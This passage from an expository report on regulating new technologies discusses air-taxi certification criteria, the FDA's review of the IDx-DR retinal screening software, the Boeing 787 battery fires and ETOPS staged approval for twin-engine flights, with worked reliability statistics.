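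The main difference from the American criteria is that the strictness of the European requirements depends on the aircraft's intended use. An aircraft that carries paying passengers over a congested area must meet Category Enhanced. For non-commercial flights elsewhere, the lighter Category Basic is enough. *Special Condition Vtol* (2024), a conference paper, says these levels are based on what the public expects of the new aircraft, with the most protection for airline-style passengers and people on the ground.

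Several commenters asked the FAA to adopt the European text. The FAA replied that its criteria cover only the design, and that it approves operations separately. It added that the European document sets general requirements for a class of aircraft, while its own criteria were for one model. It thought the European wording was too narrow on some points, including vibration, for which it wrote a broader rule. It moved closer to the European text on structural failures after comments and a three-day meeting with EASA in the autumn of 2023. Joby must now prevent any single structural failure from having a catastrophic effect.

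Europe's approach seems better at protecting the public, because a manufacturer that wants to fly passengers over a city knows from the start that it must meet the higher level. In the United States, whether it must do so depends on operating rules from a different part of the FAA than the one that certifies the aircraft. The dispute over classifying air taxis showed that the two parts do not always coordinate.

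Tailoring criteria to one aircraft let the FAA remove requirements irrelevant to Joby's design. This advantage may be small, because eleven weeks later the FAA's *Special Class Airworthiness Criteria for the Archer Aviation, Inc. Model M001 Powered-Lift* (2024) used much the same wording for an aircraft with 12 engines, half of which do not tilt.

### Software that diagnoses eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. IDx-DR, from a company built on research at the University of Iowa, is software that screens photographs of the eye for this damage. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the pictures, and the software reports whether it has detected "more than mild" disease, without a specialist checking the result. IDx-DR was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the FDA authorised.

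The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, identifies three main risks. All three concern wrong or missing results, because the camera itself could do little physical harm. The FDA matched each risk with special controls.

| Risk | Special controls | What the company provided |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses disease, and treatment comes late | Clinical testing, software checks, a protocol for later changes, and warnings in the labelling | A 900-patient trial, a hazard analysis, and advice to keep seeing an eye doctor |
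| The software reports disease that is not there, and the patient has unnecessary procedures | Clinical testing, software checks and a protocol for later changes | The same trial and hazard analysis |
| The operator takes poor pictures | Labelling, training, and tests of whether the training works | A four-hour course, tested on people who had never photographed an eye |

The company enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. After the newly trained operator had obtained a result from the software, a professional photographer took more detailed images with a different camera. Three expert readers graded those images without seeing the software's result, and the majority grade was treated as correct.

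The company and the FDA could not adjust the trial's thresholds afterwards to suit the results. The threshold for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software detects, was 85%. The threshold for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears, was 82.5%. Among the 819 participants with usable results, the software detected 173 of the 198 who had the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%).

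IDx-DR therefore passed, but only narrowly on sensitivity. The 95% confidence interval ran from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true sensitivity could be below the threshold. Another 35 participants had no complete grading from the expert readers. If all of them had the disease, sensitivity would be 80.7%, according to Innolitics' copy of the summary.

The FDA accepted a sensitivity of 87% mainly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch what the first one missed. The software also found every participant above a certain level of severity, but it missed 3 of the 19 people whose cross-sectional scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. The same sensitivity would be much harder to defend for a disease that can blind or kill within weeks.

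The FDA also required each device's labelling to describe the patients in its trial. This description matters because the share of positive results that are correct depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. The company had deliberately recruited people with poorly controlled diabetes. About 24% of those analysed had the disease the software detects, and 73% of the positive results were correct. If a clinic tested 1,000 patients and only 10% had the disease, the same software would correctly flag about 87 of the 100 who had it and wrongly flag about 95 of the 900 who did not. Fewer than half of its positive results would be correct.

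Updates pose a danger that is much less common with ordinary devices. The special controls require a protocol that describes how large a technical change must be before it could affect safety or effectiveness, and for IDx-DR a change of that size means a new submission to the FDA. The agency went further in June 2026, when it set special controls for a type of machine-learning software that takes measurements from medical scans (FDA, 2026). The definition of this device type includes a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out in advance what the manufacturer may alter.

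### Therapies designed for one patient

A product made for one person can't be tested in a trial with 900 participants. In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated an infant, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy designed to correct his own mutation, which kept his liver from clearing ammonia properly. Another child with the same disease may have a different mutation and need a different edit.

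In November 2025, two senior FDA officials, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, described a "plausible mechanism pathway" for such therapies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Their criteria concern the way the therapy works:

1. Doctors know the specific biological abnormality that causes the disease.
2. The therapy acts on that abnormality or something close to it.
3. Researchers know how the disease progresses without treatment.
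4. Tests confirm that the therapy reached its target, for example that the edit took place.
5. The patient's condition improves.

If a manufacturer succeeds with several patients in a row, each with a slightly different therapy, the evidence can support approval of the method the therapies share. A regulator can then learn from a series of products even if no two are the same. This route depends on knowing the cause of the disease, so it suits single-gene disorders and would be little use for most common illnesses. It is also poor at detecting rare or slow harms. An unintended edit might cause cancer years later, and testing on a handful of patients would probably not reveal the risk in time. Prasad and Makary therefore wanted manufacturers to keep collecting evidence after approval.

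In February 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on this approach, covering gene editing and certain RNA-based therapies. Draft guidance does not bind the agency or manufacturers, and it does not change the legal standard for approval.

### Outcomes or detailed instructions

A performance-based criterion states the result that a product must achieve, while a prescriptive one specifies a design feature, a test or a number. Commenters disagreed about the FAA's draft criterion for Joby's flight controls. Some thought it so prescriptive that it could conflict with automated controls, while others thought it too vague to guide the makers of novel aircraft. The FAA removed some details and added a requirement to warn the crew when the controls are near their limits.

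Prescriptive criteria are easier to check and harder to dispute, but they work only if the product fails in the way that whoever wrote them expected. The FAA had good reason to keep the standard load test for propellers, because it expected Joby's propellers to fail in much the same way as ordinary ones. The bird-scaring device was a poor candidate for a prescriptive criterion because nobody had shown that it worked.

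A sound failure limit can have a different effect on a new product. The criteria allow each propeller no more than one hazardous failure per ten million flight hours, the same limit as for conventional aircraft. The JAS4-1 has six propellers, so the limit for all six together is six failures per ten million flight hours, or about one per 1.7 million. The FAA rejected a complaint that the limit was too lenient and relied on the safety analysis of the whole aircraft to deal with catastrophic effects.

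Performance-based criteria let engineers find better solutions, but they can leave the hardest question for later. Under the criteria, an engine must survive its temperature limits "plus an acceptable margin", and somebody still has to decide what is acceptable. The FDA's special controls have a similar gap. eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* requires a maker of retinal software to measure the software's sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, but sets no minimum for either. The 85% threshold applied only to the IDx-DR trial. Without a fixed minimum, the FDA can demand better performance as technology improves, but a later applicant could also argue for a lower threshold.

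A reasonable compromise is to set numerical criteria for dangers already measured through experience, such as wind and bird strikes, and to describe the required outcomes for the rest. The regulator should then say who will turn each outcome into a number, and by when.

### Public comment or private negotiation

The FAA agreed a certification basis with Joby before publishing its draft criteria for comment. The FDA settled the special controls for IDx-DR without asking for public comment, 89 days after the formal submission. It was helped by a "Breakthrough Device" designation, which entitled the company to expedited review (University of Iowa, 2018). The comparison makes the FDA look a little faster than it was, because the trial was already over when those 89 days began.

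Private negotiation is quick, and the applicant can discuss trade secrets freely. But the regulator and the applicant may miss the same problem, as the FAA and Joby apparently did over "loss of thrust". Outside commenters are more likely to notice, particularly engineers who have worked on similar machines. In EASA's 227-page *SC-VTOL-01 Comment Response Document*, for example, Rolls-Royce pointed out that existing rules can keep an aircraft safe by restricting how it flies, and that the special condition did not appear to do so.

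Commenters also have interests in the outcome. Archer had reason to expect that the FAA would apply Joby's criteria to its own aircraft, and European developers already working to EASA's text would save money if the FAA adopted it. This is less of a problem when the regulator publishes its reasons, because readers can judge an argument regardless of who made it. The FAA gave its reasons for each group of comments, including those it rejected.

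One clear weakness of the process was that the FAA added the increased performance level only in the final document, so outsiders could not comment on its wording. A short second consultation on major additions would have fixed this and taken a few weeks. That delay is easy to justify when a failure could kill people and other firms are waiting to apply. For a screening test that patients can repeat, private negotiation followed by a published summary may be enough.

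## Agreeing which tests count as proof

A regulator that has written its criteria still has to decide what evidence would show that a product meets them. For Joby's air taxi, the FAA left the details of battery safety to the means of compliance. It had taken a similar approach to the large batteries of the Boeing 787, two of which failed nine days apart in January 2013.

### Issue papers

If a published standard fits the product, the manufacturer cites it in the certification plan and there is little to negotiate. If none fits, the FAA opens an issue paper, a document that records an open question and how the agency and the manufacturer settle it. According to the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), the agency used to handle such questions in conversation and by letter, and many were discovered only late in a programme. The most common type of issue paper concerns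 a means of compliance.

A paper normally goes through four stages:

1. The FAA states the question and its background.
2. The FAA gives its position, including what the manufacturer must do.
3. The manufacturer replies, and the FAA usually copies the reply into the paper word for word.
4. The FAA writes a conclusion, which becomes the requirement.

The second and third stages can repeat several times. A manufacturer that wants to use an unfamiliar test may state its position first.

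The FAA's sample paper turns a vague requirement for engine mounts into a test that an engineer can set up. A rule requires mounts near a possible engine fire to be "fireproof", which the regulations define as equivalent to steel. The paper's imaginary manufacturer has made its mounts of titanium, which may not carry loads as well as steel when hot. The FAA therefore requires the manufacturer to hold the mounts in a flame of 2,000 degrees for 15 minutes while they bear a load. For the first five minutes, they must support the full flight loads. After that, the manufacturer can reduce the load, on the assumption that the pilot has shut down the engine.

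The FAA can write the conclusion without the manufacturer's agreement, and it withholds approval until the manufacturer complies. But the manufacturer knows the design much better, and its proposals are often the starting point. The FAA also tells its staff to give direction without dictating the design.

The process has two weaknesses. The first is secrecy. Open issue papers are exempt from public disclosure, and the FAA may release closed ones only after removing trade secrets. Outsiders were able to correct the criteria for Joby's air taxi, but they rarely get that chance with the tests. The second is that staff delete earlier arguments when one side changes its position significantly and those arguments no longer bear on the outcome. This keeps the issue paper short, but it may remove a doubt that an investigator would later want to see.

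One manufacturer also complained to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the FAA has no standard timetable for the issue paper that sets the certification basis. FAA officials replied that some new firms apply too early because they want the paper as a milestone to show investors (GAO's *Electric Aircraft* (2026)).

### Nine conditions for the Boeing 787 battery

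In September 2004, Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries in the 787. One would be the main battery, and an identical one would start the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity. The liquid in these batteries is flammable, unlike the liquid in the lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries that the FAA's rules covered.

The main danger was thermal runaway. If a lithium-ion cell gets hot enough, chemical reactions inside it produce more heat, and the cell may burst open and release burning liquid. The heat can then set off the next cell. Each 787 battery had eight cells packed into one metal case.

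In an issue paper of March 2006, the FAA wrote that lithium-ion batteries were significantly more prone than older types to internal failures that lead to thermal runaway. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) set nine requirements for the 787's batteries. Under Condition 2, their design "must preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". Condition 6 required protection against the most heat that a short circuit could produce in the whole battery or in individual cells. The other conditions covered matters such as toxic gas, leaks, charging and maintenance.

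Only a pilots' union sent the FAA comments. Among other things, it asked that the crew have a way to put out a battery fire. The agency left the conditions unchanged, replying that they were meant to prevent such fires.

These were sound criteria. A battery that really met condition 2 could not have failed as the two batteries did in 2013.

### The proof Boeing offered

Boeing had hired the French firm Thales to design part of the electrical system, and Thales hired GS Yuasa, a Japanese firm, to make the batteries. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke, and the cells next to it warmed up but did not burst.

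Boeing concluded from this test, and from GS Yuasa's experience with similar cells, that a short circuit inside a cell would produce nothing worse than smoke, which the ventilation could clear. It believed only overcharging could start a fire, and it set a limit of one such event in a billion flight hours.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, later found several differences between the test and the aeroplane. In the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the main ones are:

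- GS Yuasa used a prototype, and the design changed twice afterwards.
- The battery's metal case was not grounded, whereas on the aeroplane wiring connects the case to the electrical system.
- The battery was at a temperature typical of its compartment in flight, around 50–59°F, although its maximum operating temperature was 158°F.
- GS Yuasa documented only one such test. The three firms said there had been others, but the NTSB found no records of them.

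Two battery failures were also warnings. In the same month as the nail test, a 787 development battery caught fire at the firm designing the charger. The suspected cause was a short circuit inside one cell, followed by overcharging of at least one other. In July 2009, a cell in another battery burst during a test of the electrical system. The FAA knew about both failures. GS Yuasa and Thales responded by improving the protection against charging faults, which fitted the belief that charging was the real danger.

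The maximum temperature was a borrowed assumption, like "loss of thrust" in the draft criteria for Joby. Boeing had reused the 158°F limit for nickel-cadmium batteries on other aeroplanes. In the NTSB's tests, the lithium-ion cells began to heat themselves at 144°F.

### A plan without a short-circuit test

In January 2007, the FAA approved Boeing's plan for proving the battery safe. It published the draft special conditions three months later, and the final ones took effect that November. The agency had therefore accepted the method of proof before it finished writing the requirements. Boeing could have revised the plan afterwards, but the battery was still certified without a test that forced a cell into thermal runaway.

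Representatives of Boeing and the FAA explained why at a hearing in 2013. They had taken condition 2 to cover only failures that produced both smoke and fire, and had believed that only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure (NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014)). An informal test of a prototype had therefore helped determine which formal tests Boeing would need. It also narrowed the meaning of the criterion, because condition 2 did not require a test for short circuits if they could not cause a fire.

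Nobody had written the argument down in a form that a reviewer could check. The NTSB found no document connecting each condition to the relevant hazards, assumptions and test results. The available minutes of Boeing's monthly meetings with the FAA did not mention the assumption that thermal runaway would stay in one cell. Boeing had said it was following draft FAA guidance that required manufacturers to justify their assumptions, or add a margin of safety where they couldn't. A simple table with a row for each condition would probably have shown that condition 2 had no test for short circuits.

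### Two failures and a grounding

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. The aeroplane had flown only 169 hours. A mechanic saw flames at the battery for the auxiliary power unit, where a short circuit in one cell had set off the others. The passengers had already left, and one firefighter was slightly hurt. On 16 January, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787, which made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. The FAA grounded US 787s the same day, and authorities in other countries stopped flights too.

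American and Japanese investigators then repeated the nail test under different conditions.

| Who ran the test | Grounded? | Starting temperature | Did runaway spread to other cells? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | About 50–59°F | No |
| American investigators | Yes, by one wire | 52–57°F | No, but electricity arced to the case and the wire melted |
| American investigators | No | 158°F | Yes, to all the cells |
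| Japanese investigators | No | 86°F | No |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 86°F | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 158°F | Yes |

The Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) concluded that the 2006 test very likely did not cause runaway because the battery had no ground wire (JTSB (2014)). With a ground connection, a swollen cell that touches the case can send a large current through it, and the resulting arc adds heat. The American results fit this explanation less well, since runaway spread in the ungrounded battery but not in the grounded one, although the grounded test used only one of the aeroplane's several ground connections. Heat and grounding probably both matter, and GS Yuasa had tested the mildest combination of the two in the table, but six tests are too few to separate their effects.

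Even the method used to cause the short circuit affects the result. When the NTSB tested single cells using a nail, a dent and a heating pad, the highest temperature at the same spot ranged from about 464°F to 707°F. Experts had not agreed on which method best imitates a real fault. A regulator that writes only "test for internal short circuits" therefore leaves out much of the requirement, including which method to use.

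### The fix and the later standard

Boeing added insulation between the cells, changed the charger and put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure, with a duct to carry smoke and gas out of the aeroplane. The FAA approved the new design on 19 April 2013, about three months after the grounding.

The investigators never established exactly what had caused the short circuits. Boeing could return the 787 to service anyway because its safety argument had changed. It now had to show that the enclosure would protect the aeroplane even if every cell burned, whereas before it had to show that a fire would almost never start. A few severe tests can support the new claim, which also depends less on knowing what might cause a failure. When a cell burst in a redesigned battery at Narita in Japan in January 2014, there was no fire.

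In March 2014, a joint FAA and Boeing team concluded that both organisations had effective processes for finding and correcting problems before and after certification. That November, however, the NTSB attributed the Boston fire to Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA's failure to notice this. The NTSB's judgement is easier to defend, because those processes did not catch the problem before the aeroplane carried passengers.

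An industry standard for such batteries, DO-311, came out in 2008, after the FAA had approved Boeing's plan. A committee that the FAA set up in 2006 wrote it at RTCA, a body that develops aviation standards. The committee's members included Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa. The FAA accepted the standard as a means of compliance, but its tests left out some details of how a battery is installed in an aircraft, including the ground wire.

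After the fires, the FAA told the NTSB that a revised standard would reflect the need for a test that drives one cell into runaway. The FAA's *AC 20-184* (2015) gave manufacturers guidance on proving that they met the special conditions. According to the FAA, RTCA approved the revised standard, DO-311A, on 19 December 2017, ten years after the criterion was set. The FAA's *Guidance on Testing and Installation of Rechargeable Lithium Battery and Battery Systems* (2025) is a draft update to the agency's guidance.

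Regulators also have to agree which tests count as proof for batteries that propel an aircraft. In a joint white paper, EASA and the FAA set out high-level requirements for these batteries but left a specific standard on thermal runaway as a long-term goal. The paper covers air taxis such as Joby's.

### What a clean test record can prove

The nail test was not representative of conditions on the aeroplane. Even if it had matched them exactly, it would have been weak evidence, because GS Yuasa documented only one run.

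As in the earlier example of 1,000 test flights, a product that fails each trial with probability p has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n independent trials in a row. The highest failure rate that a tester cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. The approximation is poor when n is very small, so a single clean trial needs the exact formula, which gives 1 − p = 0.05, or p = 95%. GS Yuasa's result was therefore compatible with a battery in which runaway spreads 19 times out of 20. To show that it spreads less than 5% of the time, the firm would have needed 59 clean tests. Even those would have proved little about the aeroplane if all the batteries had been cool and ungrounded.

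The same rule applies to hours of operation. For airliners, FAA guidance sets the limit for a catastrophic failure at less than one in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would take 750 years to fly that many. If one failure occurred, the total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

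### Checking the estimate of one in 10 million

Boeing estimated that a cell in the 787's battery would burst about once in 10 million flight hours. It based the figure on around 14,000 of GS Yuasa's industrial cells, none of which had failed.

That many cells could in principle support such a low figure. The battery has eight cells, so one event per 10 million battery hours means one per 80 million cell hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 240 million cell hours without an event, which 14,000 cells running continuously would reach in about two years. It is less clear that the cells actually reached that total. Michael Sinnett, Boeing's chief project engineer for the 787, spoke only of "millions of operating hours" at the 2013 hearing (AINonline's *Boeing, FAA Describe 787 Battery Certification Process*).

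Even a long enough record would have been about industrial batteries, not the aeroplane's battery. The NTSB found that GS Yuasa's method of calculation was normal for the industry, but it found no documented comparison of how the two kinds of battery would be used. For example, only the aeroplane's battery goes through repeated changes of altitude.

The 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. If the estimate was right, the expected number of events by then was 52,000/10,000,000, or 0.0052. For rare independent events with an expected number m, the chance of two or more is about m²/2, which here is about 1 in 74,000. If the estimate applied separately to each of the aeroplane's two batteries, the chance was about 1 in 18,500.

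Sinnett told the hearing that an event early in the life of a fleet "doesn't automatically change our assumptions". That is reasonable for a single event, because an airliner has thousands of parts and some part will fail unusually early by chance. But chance is a poor explanation for two failures of the same part in nine days.

Two events suggest a rate of about one per 26,000 hours, but with so few events the 95% range is wide, from one per 7,000 to one per 215,000. Even the lowest rate in that range is more than 45 times the earlier estimate. The JTSB later counted three events in under 250,000 hours, or about one per 83,000.

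### How anyone can trust one in a billion

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, applied this reasoning to software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They argued that nobody can test a program for long enough to measure failure rates as low as aviation demands. Even 10,000 computers running day and night would need 34 years to complete 3 billion hours of testing.

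The usual reply is that engineers can test the components instead of the whole system. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, and either can fly it alone. Each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion. The manufacturer needs only about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure to establish each computer's rate.

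The proof then depends on the parts failing independently. Butler and Finelli cited experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Proving that two programs fail independently at such low rates would itself take an impossible amount of testing. The 787's battery had the same problem in physical form, because its eight cells shared a case and heat from one could destroy the next.

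Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an observer initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, then watches a system run for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and only a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. Anyone much more confident than this must be relying on something besides the test, such as trust in the design or its makers.

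That trust can be reasonable. John Rushby, a computer scientist, has argued that careful design and checking can justify some confidence that a program has no dangerous faults. Suppose reviewers are 90% sure that a program is faultless, and that any fault would cause a failure about once in 10,000 hours. After 50,000 hours without a failure, the chance that a fault remains falls from 10% to less than 0.1%. But if the fault would cause a failure only once in 10 million hours, the same record barely lowers that 10% chance. The argument makes good use of design evidence, but it works best for faults that testing could find fairly soon anyway.

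Airliners do seem to be about as reliable as regulators require, and anyone who accepts these arguments has to explain how. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues that tests and calculations cannot establish such reliability in advance, because they never reproduce the real world exactly. He says manufacturers achieve it by changing designs slowly, flying large numbers of similar aircraft for decades and learning from each failure. On his account, regulators know a new airliner is safe mainly from its resemblance to old ones. They relied on service records more openly when they let twin-engined aircraft fly further from airports as engines proved reliable.

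If Downer is right, a certificate means less for a radically new product than for a familiar one, even if the regulator follows the same procedure. The 787's battery fits his argument well. GS Yuasa had a good record with similar cells, but that record was a poor guide to how the cells would perform in an aeroplane.

There are two good objections. First, the 787 had enough new features to need special conditions on 13 other subjects, and only the battery led to a grounding in its early years. Engineers can evidently get a lot right without decades of service experience, though a few years without a disaster can't confirm a rate of one in a billion. Second, designers can avoid depending on a number they can't prove. The steel enclosure around the 787's battery is an example, and Littlewood and Strigini similarly favoured relying less on software when nobody can demonstrate that it is reliable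 enough.

Under Downer's argument, tests of new products are still useful for showing what happens after a failure that engineers can cause on purpose, and for measuring failures that are fairly common. They are a bad way to show that a disaster will almost never happen. When a manufacturer claims a very low probability of disaster for a new product, the regulator should ask which part of that figure comes from tests, which part comes from another product, and what would happen if the figure were wrong by a factor of 100.

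### Who is competent to judge

To ask those questions, a regulator needs people who understand the technology. The NTSB found that FAA staff relied mainly on Boeing's expertise to decide which tests the 787's battery needed. The FAA staff also consulted members of the RTCA committee.

By 2000, researchers in federal programmes on car batteries had found that a short circuit inside a lithium-ion cell could cause thermal runaway, which could spread to other cells. If the FAA had consulted them, it might well have required a short-circuit test. The NTSB recommended that the FAA set up a panel of independent experts, where feasible, to advise on the proof required for each new technology. The panel should start as early as possible, because manufacturers settle their designs early and later changes are expensive.

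Independent experts have limits too. A battery chemist may not know how an aeroplane is wired, and the people who know a new technology best often work for firms that sell it. But the 787's reviewers needed someone to tell them that the nail test was too mild, and a car-battery researcher with no financial stake in the aeroplane could have done that.

The NTSB also recommended written guidance and training for the FAA's engineers. The engineers would check that manufacturers state and justify their assumptions, and that each special condition leads to a suitable test. This is cheaper than hiring specialists and would help with any technology, because a reviewer without a degree in chemistry can still notice that a critical assumption depends on a single test.

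Expertise is still a problem with electric aircraft. Four of the seven manufacturers GAO interviewed said the FAA had too few experts in electric propulsion. Manufacturers have an interest in blaming the regulator for delays, and the sample was small. But FAA officials also said in July 2025 that two certification branches were short of eight full-time staff with experience in the field. By March 2026, the agency said shortages were not slowing these projects. It had hired engineers in propulsion and other critical fields, and it could call on its senior technical advisers. However, it had not acted on GAO's 2021 recommendation to measure skills gaps across all its most important occupations, so it is hard to know how well the new staff match the need.

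Agreeing on tests is difficult when an agency rarely sees the technology. Of the 16,788 certification projects the FAA had received since 2018, only 23, or about 1 in 730, involved electric propulsion. An agency that staffs for its ordinary work will have few people who understand such projects, and they have to learn on the job while doing their other work.

Delegating the work to manufacturers would relieve the FAA's shortage of experts, and three of the seven manufacturers complained that the agency would not do so. The FAA replied that it cannot safely delegate work on electric propulsion until it has more experience and settled procedures. That is the right policy after the 787 and the 737 MAX, where Boeing employees acting for the FAA did much of the checking. But it means the FAA must pay for enough experts of its own to avoid delaying certification.

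## Approving in stages

Tests before release cannot show that a new product will almost never fail, but ordinary use adds evidence every day. Under staged approval, a regulator permits a little use, measures the results, and permits more if they are good enough. This kind of rule has four parts:

1. a starting permission, narrow enough that early failures should do little harm
2. a quantity that the regulator measures while people use the product within that permission
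3. a threshold that the quantity has to meet
4. a wider permission for products that meet it

Twin-engined airliners that cross oceans are a good example, because the FAA put a number on every part.

### From 60 minutes to 180

An airliner with two engines can fly on one, but if both fail far out at sea, it will probably end up in the water. Since 1953, an American rule has therefore kept twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes of an adequate airport unless the FAA authorises more, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). The FAA calculates the 60 minutes at the aircraft's cruising speed on one engine in still air. The limit suited the piston engines of the time, which failed about once every 4,000 hours (DeSantis, *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, 2013).

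Jet engines were far more reliable. By the early 1980s Boeing and Airbus were building twin-engine jets that could cross the Atlantic, but the rule forced them to take detours. Boeing asked for a change in 1983. The head of the FAA doubted that one engine could power all the other critical systems, and reportedly became less opposed after Boeing added spare electrical power and fire suppression in the cargo hold. On 1 February 1985, TWA flew a Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris under a 75-minute limit, with eleven FAA representatives on board watching the engine readings.

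That June the FAA began to allow up to 120 minutes, and in 1988 it raised the limit to 180. Pilots and regulators call the scheme ETOPS, which originally stood for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes. The FAA (2007) later turned its guidance into binding rules and added a stage beyond 180 minutes.

| Starting permission | What the FAA measures | Threshold | Next permission |
|---|---|---|---|
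| 60 minutes | Engine shutdowns in flight, over at least 250,000 engine hours | 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours | 120 minutes |
| 120 minutes | The same, after a year of service at 120 minutes | 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours | 180 minutes |
| 180 minutes | The same | 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours | More than 180 minutes |

The thresholds apply to the rate over the previous 12 months across all aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine. A combination with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can get 120-minute approval only if the manufacturer lists fixes that should bring the rate down to 0.02. The airline has to qualify too. Under the 1988 guidance, it normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft for 120-minute approval, and another year of flying at 120 minutes for 180-minute approval.

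CustomsMobile's copy of the federal rules, checked in September 2026, still has the 250,000 hours and the 0.05 and 0.02 limits.

### A failure common enough to count

The FAA wanted to prevent crashes after a double engine failure, but these were too rare for counting them to teach it much, so it counted single engine shutdowns instead. At the 180-minute ceiling of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, 250,000 engine hours should produce five shutdowns.

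A count of only five shutdowns is enough to distinguish a good engine from a mediocre one. An engine with a true rate of 0.05 would average 12.5 shutdowns over the same period and would have five or fewer only about 1.5% of the time.

Small fleets are harder to judge. The FAA gives the example of an airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft, each flying 10 hours a day. They accumulate 730,000 engine hours a year and can have seven shutdowns without exceeding a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours. An airline with ten such aircraft exceeds that rate after a single shutdown and stays above it for a year. The FAA therefore promised not to revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high rate. It first looks for a common cause, and if that cause is in how the airline runs its programme, it may shorten the permitted distance or withdraw the approval.

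Measuring something can also change what people do. A crew that sees a warning light can leave the engine idling instead of shutting it down, which keeps the event out of the statistics. Defense Daily warned that this might raise the risk of a much worse engine failure, and suggested tracking idled engines as well. The FAA's 2007 definition of a shutdown still excludes an engine that keeps running but produces too little thrust, though it includes one that the pilot switches off and on again, however briefly.

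### The chance of losing both engines

With a shutdown rate in hand, anyone can estimate the risk that the rule exists to control. Take an eight-hour flight with a three-hour diversion and a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, or 0.00002 per hour. The chance that either engine stops at some point is about 2 × 8 × 0.00002, or 0.00032. The chance that the other engine then stops during the diversion is 3 × 0.00002, or 0.00006. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is:

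0.00032 × 0.00006 = 0.0000000192, or about 1 in 52 million flights

Pierre Sprey, a statistician whom Defense Daily consulted, arrived at the same figure. At 1,000 such flights a day, that figure would mean one double failure every 143 years. The estimate is probably too high for independent failures, since most shutdowns happen during take-off and climb, when an airport is usually close.

The calculation multiplies the shutdown rate by itself, so halving the rate cuts the risk to a quarter. This explains how the FAA could let aircraft fly further from land without accepting more risk. At the 120-minute stage, with a rate of 0.05, the same calculation gives a risk of 1 in 12.5 million. An aircraft approved for 180 minutes could fly 50% further from an airport, but the stricter threshold made a double failure about a quarter as likely.

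All of this assumes that the engines fail independently, the same assumption that caused trouble with paired flight computers and battery cells. Suppose that one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. That adds 0.00032 × 0.001 to the chance of losing both engines, raising it to about 1 in 2.9 million flights, or one every eight years at 1,000 flights a day. Shared causes would then account for nearly all the risk, even though they would be too rare to noticeably affect the shutdown rate.

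A single problem can stop both engines. In July 1983 an Air Canada 767 ran out of fuel at 40,000 feet because of a mistake in converting units, and the captain glided it to a disused air base. In August 2001 an Air Transat A330 lost both engines after a fuel leak and glided to the Azores. More engines would not have helped either crew. ETOPS therefore includes precautions that have little to do with the shutdown rate, such as restrictions on maintaining both engines at the same time and, since 2007, a low-fuel warning on new designs.

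A 1987 MIT study for the FAA found another gap. The permitted distance assumed still air, but a headwind could lengthen a diversion by 20% or more. A 120-minute diversion might then take 144 minutes, while the equipment for suppressing a cargo fire might last only a little over 120. Some airlines had also discovered problems when they practised a diversion on one engine, which the FAA did not require. The agency released the study a year later, after the pilots' union requested it under freedom of information law.

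Twin-engined ETOPS flights increased from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to 0.01 or lower, half the rate the FAA had once thought was the best possible. Engines would have improved somewhat anyway, but ETOPS gave manufacturers and airlines a strong reason to fix each fault. DeSantis concluded in 2013 that no ETOPS flight had crashed because of a danger the scheme was meant to address.

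### How the Boeing 777 skipped the wait

The stages created a problem for the Boeing 777, a large twin-engine jet designed for long routes. Its new engines would have needed 250,000 engine hours before it could fly far from land, and its airlines would have needed two years of experience to reach 180 minutes. The rival Airbus A340 had four engines, so it could cross the Pacific from the day of delivery. Boeing had reason to worry about losing sales, because Qantas had already chosen one engine over another that it turned down for lacking the hours for ETOPS.

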